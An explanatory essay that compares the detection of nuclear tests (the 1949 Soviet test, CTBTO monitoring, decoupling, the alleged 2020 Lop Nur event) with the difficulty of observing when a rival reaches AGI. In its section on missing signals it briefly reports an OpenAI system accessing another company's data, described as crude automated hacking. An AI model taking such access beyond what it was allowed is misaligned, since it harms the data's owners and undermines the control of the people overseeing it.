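# Why AI Development Has No Equivalent of a Nuclear Test, and What That Means for Monitoring a Rival

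## What a nuclear test settles, and what an AI threshold is

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device to learn, or to show, whether it works. The Soviet Union carried out its first on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. It kept the test secret, but the US president announced it less than four weeks later. A government that wants to deter a rival, match it or negotiate with it has to know roughly what the rival is capable of, and test explosions have often revealed this for nuclear weapons. Several writers now ask whether anything would similarly reveal that a rival state had built a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI).

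### The Soviet test of 1949

In 1945, American predictions of when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from two years to twenty to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later narrowed the range but moved further from the right answer. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they circulated the same dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded one. An interagency committee's estimate of 1 July 1949 also gave mid-1950 as the earliest date. In a covering note for the State Department, Gordon Arneson added that the Soviets could not have enough fuel before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors.

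The analysts could not see the Soviet programme directly, so they reasoned from the supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore on Soviet territory. But a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is good for separating uranium metal from its ore, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because it did not fit their ore figures.

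The evidence that overturned the estimate came from a routine patrol on 3 September, when a US Air Force WB-29, a bomber adapted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers to catch dust from the air. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the first paper barely qualified for an alert after three hours at 18,000 feet. It gave a count of 85 radioactive decays a minute, and the alarm level was 50, which the Air Force had recently lowered from 100, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's classified journal. A second paper from the same aircraft gave 153. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111, as Burr (2009) notes in a collection of declassified documents.

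By 7 September chemists had found fission products, the lighter atoms left when heavy nuclei split. Both bombs and reactors produce them. *How the U.S. Detected Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) summarises the list of possible causes that the CIA director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Harry Truman two days later: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano that had just erupted in Japan, gas from America's plutonium works at Hanford, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. The Air Force sent out 92 special flights, which brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. Scientists used the proportions of different fission products to date the event to the last days of August, and meteorologists traced the air back to Asia.

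William Webster, the defence secretary's deputy for atomic energy, expected people to doubt this evidence because it was indirect, it needed expert interpretation, and some would not want to believe that the American monopoly had ended years ahead of forecast. He proposed a panel of eminent scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research. The panel concluded that the debris was consistent with a bomb resembling the one the United States had tested in New Mexico in 1945. Other evidence later confirmed the test. The composition of plutonium in rainwater collected in Alaska pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident, and analysts who re-examined sound recordings found faint signals that placed the blast at Semipalatinsk, with a yield of about 20 kilotons.

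Even so, according to Iskander Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, some "high-level doubters" were convinced only after they saw corroborating intelligence. Truman himself may never have been fully convinced. Soon after leaving office in 1953, he told an interviewer, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* noted that this contradicted his own announcements, and a congressional committee replied that a board of leading physicists had reached its finding unanimously.

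On 23 September officials met to settle the text and timing of the announcement, and one recommendation was to wait a few days for more chemical analysis. Then the president's secretary, Steven Early, learned by telephone that a rumour of the test had reached the news wires, and Truman's statement went out at once. In the statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, Truman said the government had evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union in the past few weeks. He did not use the word "bomb", but reporters did, as the dispatch in Papers Past's *Russians Have Bomb* shows. The Soviet news agency TASS attributed the blast to construction work.

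### What the explosion did

The explosion showed the people who built the device that it worked. Until that morning they had only theory and components to go on, and nobody on the Soviet side could be sure. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the Soviet project, telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" When the man said yes, Beria rang Stalin, who already knew, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*.

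The test also informed the rival, whether or not its builders wanted it to. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already declared in 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret. American newspapers put the boast in headlines, though Time's *To Shake in Our Shoes* observed that American scientists had been saying as much for two years. The fallout was much harder to dismiss than a speech, and it reached Washington although Moscow wanted secrecy, chiefly to avoid spurring the American programme. In October the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) worked backwards from the explosion to infer that the Soviets must have had a reactor making plutonium since about October 1948.

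Finally, the test gave diplomats and lawmakers a dated event to act on. Truman used his announcement to renew the call for international control of atomic energy. In January 1950 he ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). In April an interagency report known as NSC 68 called for massive military spending, and Burr counts the Soviet test among the things that prompted it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. When India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions under a statute triggered by a detonation, so officials did not first have to establish how advanced either programme was.

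None of this showed Washington how many bombs Stalin had. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the American Northwest. But the Soviet Union, Burr writes, had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953. The explosion showed that one device had worked, but estimates of everything else remained as fallible as before.

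### Models, training and the idea of a threshold

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (many billions of them in large models) that determine how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Computers set these weights in a training run. They feed the model huge quantities of text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file that an engineer can copy, run and train further.

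Strategists worry about two levels of AI ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, though writers disagree about which work, how well, and with how much help. Superintelligence, as Rehman defines it, surpasses humans in every cognitive field. Policy papers often describe either one as a threshold that a country will cross, but neither is much like a threshold in physics.

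A nuclear weapon depends on a physical threshold. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which may split others. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, so that after *n* generations a single fission has led to about *k*ⁿ fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. At *k* = 2, a fair approximation for a bomb, about eighty generations split roughly a kilogram of plutonium in about a microsecond and release a little under 20 kilotons. The size of the explosion is a matter of degree, since a badly made device can fizzle, but the threshold at *k* = 1 does not depend on anyone's definition.

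An AI threshold is a line that people draw on a scale and can redraw, though they may have good reasons for where they put it. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, gave senators an example that also appears in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). A company announces a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. That would alter the balance between attack and defence in computer networks, but nothing in the model changes at the millionth programmer. An analyst who drew the line at a hundred thousand programmers, or at the top 10%, would put the crossing earlier, and one who cared about biology or military planning would measure something else.

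Intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, is the strongest candidate for an exception. If each generation sped up the work on the next by enough, progress could accelerate itself, somewhat as a chain reaction does. Whether this would happen is an open question, since research also needs chips, experiments and time. The change would probably be gradual, with people handing the work to AI one part at a time, so even the researchers involved might disagree about which month it happened.

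### The missing air filters

Rehman doubts that great powers will see clearly how far and how fast their rivals are moving in AI, and so recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. He points to two past surprises, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the low-cost models that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced. He considers the 1949 test a much easier case because aircraft could collect the evidence, yet some people still doubted it. He expects no equivalent of the filter papers when someone deploys the first superintelligence. He thinks neither side will have good enough intelligence to tell when AI has reached the threshold or when a loop of self-improvement has properly begun, and that acceptance will come late and in stages.

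Rehman's examples support his claim about forecasting better than his claim about confirmation. Forecasters failed to anticipate Sputnik and DeepSeek, and the first Soviet nuclear test came in 1949, almost four years before the date they considered most probable. But confirmation followed quickly in all three cases. Anyone could track the satellite, outsiders could run the models DeepSeek published, and filters caught the Soviet debris within a week. The important claim for AI is that confirmation might fail too. Rehman has no past case of that. His argument rests on the nature of AI thresholds, which people define and which a model can cross without emitting anything a distant instrument could detect.

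That seems broadly right, but it matters more for some of the three things a test does than for others. Builders lose the least, because a developer can run a model on thousands of tasks in an afternoon and learn a good deal about what it can do without one decisive trial. But the developer has no single result that would settle disputes about the model. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports this claim by the heads of two leading AI companies. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI outruns human control or understanding. In the same article, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft looked at an incident in which an OpenAI system accessed data belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and saw only crude automated hacking, with no sign of superintelligence.

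Rivals lose more than developers do from AI's lack of an equivalent to a nuclear test. The 1949 Soviet test showed Beria that his device worked, but it also unavoidably released radioactive debris that revealed the test to Washington. An AI developer can keep its model's tests private. Outsiders may still learn something from products on sale, published weights, company announcements, and the chips and power stations that training requires, and Mitre's scenario begins with a company voluntarily making such an announcement. But a government or firm that wants secrecy can withhold much of this, and the physical signs are about as indirect as evidence of a model's abilities as uranium ore was of the Soviet bomb. Proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, depend on detecting that bid in time, as AI Frontiers'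 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.

AI currently offers law and diplomacy almost no equivalent of a nuclear test. Legislators can choose a number, such as an amount of computation or an examination score, and attach duties to it. But somebody has to report the number, and a rival state can dispute both the figure and the choice of scale. In 1949, American officials told reporters that the Russians were unlikely to have had a bomb without testing it, and that American instruments would have detected an earlier explosion, according to the Grey River Argus article *How Long Has Soviet Had Atom Bomb?* (1949). No government could now say with the same confidence that a rival had not yet built an AGI.

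## How a nuclear explosion is detected and identified

The aircraft that detected the Soviet fallout in 1949 had to be in the right place in the right week. Its modern replacement is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of instruments that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates from Vienna. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. According to CTBTO (2026), 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until nine more of the 44 states listed in one of its annexes ratify. The network already operates, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified, and member states receive its data and can analyse them themselves.

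### Four kinds of station

The full plan provides for 170 seismic stations, 60 infrasound stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations, 80 radionuclide stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations, which measure vibrations in the ground, contribute the most to detecting tests because every confirmed nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground.

Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea. A layer of water roughly a kilometre down traps sound and carries it for thousands of kilometres, so eleven stations can cover the oceans. Infrasound stations use sensitive barometers to record pressure waves too low in pitch for people to hear. A blast in the open air can send these waves across continents. A barometer and a seismometer at the Talgar observatory in the northern Tien Shan mountains recorded such waves from China's large atmospheric tests, according to Sokolova's *Nuclear Explosions Records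 from Lop Nor Test Site*.

Radionuclide stations pump air through filters, much as the American patrol planes did, and measure the radiation from the particles they catch. Some also trap xenon, a gas that passes through filters.

### From a tremor to a located event

A seismic station's software keeps two running averages of the strength of ground motion, one over a short recent window and the other over a much longer window. When the short average rises far enough above the long one, the software logs an arrival. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Adding their records together strengthens a real signal and averages out the noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the gain at up to the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen sensors can at best detect a signal about four times weaker than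 one sensor can, though the gain is somewhat smaller in practice. The order in which a wave crosses the sensors also gives the direction it came from.

Computers in Vienna then look for a place and time that would explain arrivals at several stations. The fastest seismic waves, P-waves, travel at about 8 kilometres a second just below the Earth's crust, so a station 800 kilometres from the source records them 50 seconds before a station 1,200 kilometres away. Each time difference confines the source to a curve on the map, and the curves from several pairs of stations cross near the source. Analysts review the results by hand. Kitov reports that about 60% of the events in their final bulletin started from the automatic list, and analysts found the rest by other means.

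Seismic monitoring misses some small events. Seismologists measure the size of distant explosions by body-wave magnitude (mb), a logarithmic scale based on P-wave amplitude, in which each whole unit means a tenfold increase. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events that the CTBTO had listed since 2003 in a region around Lop Nur, China's test site, and found the list complete only above roughly mb 4.0.

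A second method can detect smaller explosions. Analysts use the recorded waveform of a past event as a template and search new data for matches, since two events at nearly the same spot produce nearly the same waveform at a given station. Kitov says this can cut the detection threshold by a factor of ten. The gain may be larger at old test sites. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report from a centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which suggested that templates from known sites might reveal underground explosions of a few tons of TNT or less.

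### Explosion, earthquake or mine

An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. The two therefore produce different seismic waves, as the seismologist Lori Dengler explains in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (2026). An earthquake sends out a P-wave, which compresses the rock ahead of it, then a stronger S-wave, which shakes the rock from side to side, and then slow rolling waves along the surface. An explosion produces a strong P-wave and very little of the other two. Dengler used to put one seismogram of each kind on the final exam of her introductory course, and most students could tell which was the explosion. Depth also helps identify the source, because some earthquakes start tens of miles down and nobody drills test shafts that deep.

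Seismologists have used this method at least once to distinguish an earthquake near China's nuclear test site from a nuclear test. The event, of mb 4.8, occurred close to Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waveforms at Central Asian stations with older records and found them more like those of the region's past earthquakes than those of its past nuclear tests.

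Seismic waves alone don't show that an explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives push on rock in the same way. The evidence for a nuclear source is radioactive xenon, a gas that fission produces in several forms and that TNT and earthquakes don't produce. Most other fission products stay trapped in the melted rock around an underground blast, but xenon barely reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks and drift downwind.

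Reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of different xenon isotopes. Xenon-135 loses half its atoms in about nine hours, xenon-133 in about five days and xenon-131m in about twelve. Because the mixture changes at a known rate, analysts can use it to work out how long ago the fission happened and whether it came in one burst. Fifty-five days after North Korea's test of February 2013, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m in a ratio consistent with fission more than fifty days earlier, although by then less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained.

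Xenon from an underground nuclear explosion does not always escape through the rock. A station in northern Canada detected it about two weeks after North Korea's first test, in 2006, but no station found any after the second, in 2009. Analysts hardly need xenon to identify a very large explosion as nuclear, since a 100-kiloton chemical blast would require packing a hundred thousand tonnes of explosive into a mountain. They need it most for small explosions, which produce the least xenon.

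### From magnitude to yield

Once seismologists have a magnitude, they can estimate the yield. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Turned round, it becomes Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75).

North Korea's sixth and largest test took place in September 2017. The CTBTO gave it a magnitude of 6.1. Subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.2, the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons, which implies a yield of about 160 kilotons. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey registered 6.3, which implies about 290 kilotons. The difference of 0.2 between two competent networks nearly doubles the estimated yield. Either figure is at least ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so the uncertainty mattered little for deciding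 whether North Korea had a powerful weapon, but it did matter for working out which kind. North Korea said that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, which cannot be confirmed from the magnitude.

The constant 4.45 comes from Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk and does not apply to Nevada. The hot upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs more of a P-wave than the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so an explosion of the same yield measures about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units lower in Nevada. Applying Nevada's formula to a Semipalatinsk test would overstate its yield roughly threefold.

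Estimating the size of a test became a diplomatic problem after 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons could look like one of about 450. In a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It did not enter into force until 1990. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, counts some 300 further underground tests by each country in the meantime.

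In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to improve estimates of explosive yield. Each let the other's scientists measure one explosion on its own territory, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole beside the Soviet device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface timed how fast the cable shortened. In the first moments after a detonation, the speed of the shock depends mainly on the yield and the surrounding rock, so the Americans could estimate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations, which also recorded the explosion.

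Seismologists then knew both the yield and the magnitude of a Semipalatinsk test, so they could set the constant in the formula relating the two at that site. The following year, Soviet scientists published the yields of many older tests, which gave them more data for this calibration. American estimates of Soviet yields improved because the Soviet Union allowed the measurement. If a state refuses such access, its rivals have to rely on formulas calibrated at other sites.

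### A flash with no debris

An explosion can leave one kind of clear signal and nothing to corroborate it. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite, which the United States had launched to detect atmospheric tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave heats the air ahead of the fireball until that air turns opaque and hides the brighter interior. The air then cools and becomes transparent, and the light rises again.

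The White House convened a panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel found that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way not seen in earlier tests. It concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear explosion and suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have knocked off bits of the satellite, which glinted in the sun. Air Force flights collected no fallout, but the Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it thought fitted a nuclear explosion. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright again argued that the flash came from a test, citing, among other evidence, radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Suspicion has fallen mostly on Israel, perhaps with South African help, but neither country has acknowledged a test.

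Later evidence has strengthened the case that the 1979 event was a nuclear explosion, but has not settled it. Today's network would have a better chance of identifying a similar event because it has infrasound stations and far more air samplers in the southern hemisphere than existed then.

### Muffling an underground blast

A state that wants to hide a test can fire the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. In an ordinary test, the device sits tight against the rock, so the blast crushes and shakes the rock directly. In a cavity, Dengler explains, much of the energy goes into heating and compressing the air around the device, so the rock receives a weaker push.

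The United States showed in its 1966 Sterling test that firing a nuclear device in an underground cavity can weaken its seismic signal. It used a cavity left by an earlier nuclear test in a Mississippi salt dome. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that puts the largest recorded reduction, in a salt dome, at a factor of 70, which would make a 350-tonne explosion look like one of 5 tonnes. The same report expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, and Kitov gives 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-shaped spaces.

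Decoupling is a much greater obstacle to detecting small tests than large ones, because the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield. Kitov puts the radius needed to hide about one kiloton at some 20 metres. Hiding 100 kilotons would need a radius of more than 90 metres and the removal of over three million cubic metres of rock, which satellites would probably notice. Hard rock also cracks, and Kitov warns that escaping vapour could reveal a test that seismometers had missed.

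How much the network's detection limit matters depends on what a state can learn from a small test. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve designs that compress the fuel by implosion. An experienced nuclear power could learn something useful from a test below the network's limit.

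### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which China has signed but not ratified. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

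Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In a later speech in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to Newsday.

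On 6 February Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far smaller, and the data alone did not allow a confident judgement of their cause.

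Under the formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes for an explosion in direct contact with hard rock. If a cavity weakened the signal 70-fold, the true yield would be nearly 400 tonnes, and a factor of 20 to 40 would make it 110 to 220. These figures are unreliable because seismologists fitted the formula to explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger. If magnitude fell by a full unit for each tenfold drop in yield, instead of by 0.75, the estimate for direct contact would be 20 tonnes. SWP reports the State Department's estimate as 10 tonnes, or 200 to 400 if decoupled, while *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, gives the administration's undecoupled figure as 100 tonnes.

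NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which favours an explosion, but noted that earthquakes can produce the same pattern when only one station provides good data. It could neither confirm nor refute a test, and it could not locate the event precisely.

SWP is more confident. It treats the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, a sequence that does occur after underground tests. But the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, too far for one cavity, although errors of that size are plausible for such weak signals. A cavity also muffles a blast by keeping the pressure on its walls low, so a prompt collapse would be unexpected after successful decoupling, though a weak roof might still fall.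 The seismologist Steven Gibbons, quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, found an earlier signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one that American officials had lined up with past earthquakes, and any account of the event has to explain both signals.

SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes points to a nuclear explosion, because it is too large for the chemical explosions that weapons scientists may legally set off. But that estimate assumes the blast took place in a cavity, which is part of what the United States is trying to prove. If the blast was not decoupled in this way, the signal could come from a chemical explosion "of only a few to several tons", Wright says in Stone (2026), *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*. Specialists also disagree about whether the geology of Lop Nur suits decoupling. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite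 Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think it does because the site lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock.

Other data have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that China could have used another part of the site, and that a tunnel test might leave no trace visible from above. Kitov searched three days of the network's data with 76 templates and found 30 candidate events in the wider region. Most were at places with a history of activity, and their timing suggested mining. The single event that day in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin, of mb 3.87 at 10:38 UTC, was too strong to be the alleged test. It appears to be the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American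 records, about 200 kilometres from the site.

Even if everyone agreed that China had set off something nuclear, they might still disagree about whether it broke the treaty. Liang writes that the treaty's negotiators all understood it to ban explosions that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the text contains no agreed definition and that the line is hard to establish in practice. Permitted experiments with plutonium release almost no fission energy (SWP compares it to a tenth of a milligram of TNT), so distant instruments could not distinguish them from a test that had only just crossed the line.

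The evidence supports a real event with some features of an explosion, but it does not show that any explosion was nuclear. PISM (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, infers that confidence is high inside the US government because authorised members of Congress have not disputed the intelligence. That is thin support, since those members may hold evidence they cannot share or may not have looked closely. Stone lists evidence that could settle the question, such as intercepted conversations or radioactive gas collected by American aircraft near Lop Nur, but officials have not said whether they have any.

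More seismic data would help. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that Chinese seismologists must have useful records from their large domestic network, which is mostly closed to outsiders. Yeaw says China refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, but the treaty permits such visits only once it is in force.

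On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The data will go into the models and algorithms that American analysts use to detect nuclear explosions.

An explosion leaves physical traces that whoever set it off cannot erase, and several parties can record them independently and reanalyse them years later. This is true even of the weak signal from near Lop Nur in 2020. An international body operates the station in Kazakhstan that recorded it, and China and the United States both help fund the network. Analysts in Norway and elsewhere have studied the same recording without needing permission from Washington or Beijing, though they disagree about what caused the signal.

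## Nuclear thresholds crossed without a confirmed test

Some states have built nuclear weapons without leaving any of these traces. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima used a design it had never detonated. South Africa built six weapons of the same general kind and later took them apart. Most governments believe Israel has a nuclear arsenal, though it neither confirms nor denies this. Outsiders judging such programmes have had to rely on other evidence, mainly how much bomb material a state could have made.

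### Why only one of the 1945 designs needed a test

The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium or plutonium that will sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. The critical mass of a bare sphere falls with the square of its density, so squeezing the metal to twice its normal density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. A surrounding shell that reflects neutrons back lowers it further.

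The Hiroshima bomb, Little Boy, was a gun-type weapon. Ordinary explosive fired one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another, and together they exceeded the critical mass. Atomic Archive's *Designs of Two Bombs* explains that the pieces have to meet very fast. If a stray neutron starts the reaction while they are still closing, the heat pushes them apart and most of the energy is lost. Uranium-235 gives off so few stray neutrons that a gun barrel was fast enough.

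A gun was too slow for plutonium because plutonium made in a reactor contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split spontaneously and release neutrons. The designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, turned to implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium sphere go off at many points at once and squeeze it within microseconds. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even. Officials were unsure implosion would work, so they tested it at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*.

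The Manhattan Project's physicists had less reason to test Little Boy, the gun-type bomb, than the harder implosion design. The gun was simple, and enriched uranium was so scarce that they did not want to use it on a test they thought unnecessary, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information. The success of the implosion design at Trinity also reassured them. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, objects to calling the bomb untested, because Los Alamos had tested every component. He calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty" in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*. Carr is the laboratory's historian and was writing long after the bomb had worked, but the decision to use it without a full test suggests that its designers were confident. Everyone who built a gun-type weapon afterwards knew from Hiroshima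 that the principle was sound.

### South Africa and Israel

South Africa chose the gun design. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, estimates that each of the country's six weapons held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried them.

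South Africa did prepare to test, drilling shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert in the 1970s. A Soviet satellite spotted the work in 1977, Moscow alerted Washington, and foreign pressure made the government abandon the site. Engineers reopened a shaft there a decade later but exploded nothing in it. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes the flash that a Vela satellite recorded in 1979 as only a "possible" test.

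South Africa halted the programme in 1989, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. In July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are inspections and audits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors arrived that November and spent months comparing South African plants' operating records with their nuclear material accounts, according to three IAEA officials in *在南非的核查* ("Nuclear verification in South Africa") (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995).

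As the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out, South Africa's declaration to the inspectors did not mention a weapons programme, although outsiders had long suspected one. De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. By then, inspectors had been auditing the country's nuclear material for sixteen months without being told that some of it had been inside bombs. After his disclosure, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team.

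Accounts differ even on how many weapons South Africa had. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, and von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven devices, while NTI counts six. According to South African History Online (2011), the figures differ because South Africa had finished six and was still building the seventh.

Israel has not publicly accounted for its nuclear weapons programme. By 1974 American intelligence agencies had concluded that it had already made nuclear weapons. They based this on the uranium it had acquired and on its expensive missile programme, which made most sense with nuclear warheads. Later estimates of its arsenal have relied heavily on how much plutonium its reactor at Dimona could have produced, and on the photographs and descriptions that Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave a British newspaper in 1986. A plutonium weapon implies an implosion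 design, which the Americans felt they had to test. Public evidence does not show whether Israel relied on trials without a nuclear explosion, on foreign data, or on a test that nobody has confirmed.

The United States has also penalised a country based on such a judgement. A US law made most aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not certify this, and the aid stopped. Pakistan did not test a device for almost eight more years.

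### Counting material instead of explosions

IAEA inspectors seal containers of nuclear material, measure and sample the material, and check the results against the operator's records. Their basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium).

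The IAEA's significant quantity includes an allowance for manufacturing losses and is not a critical mass, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Many writers mistakenly treat it as the least material that will make a bomb. The US Energy Department, which makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so the choice of number is partly political.

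Assuming one bomb per significant quantity can also overstate an arsenal. If South Africa's uranium was about 90% uranium-235, each of its six weapons held roughly two significant quantities, so an analyst using this method would have estimated about a dozen weapons.

A weapon still needs a minimum amount of fissile material, because no design can sustain a chain reaction with too little. That minimum depends on the designer's skill, and governments keep their best figures secret.

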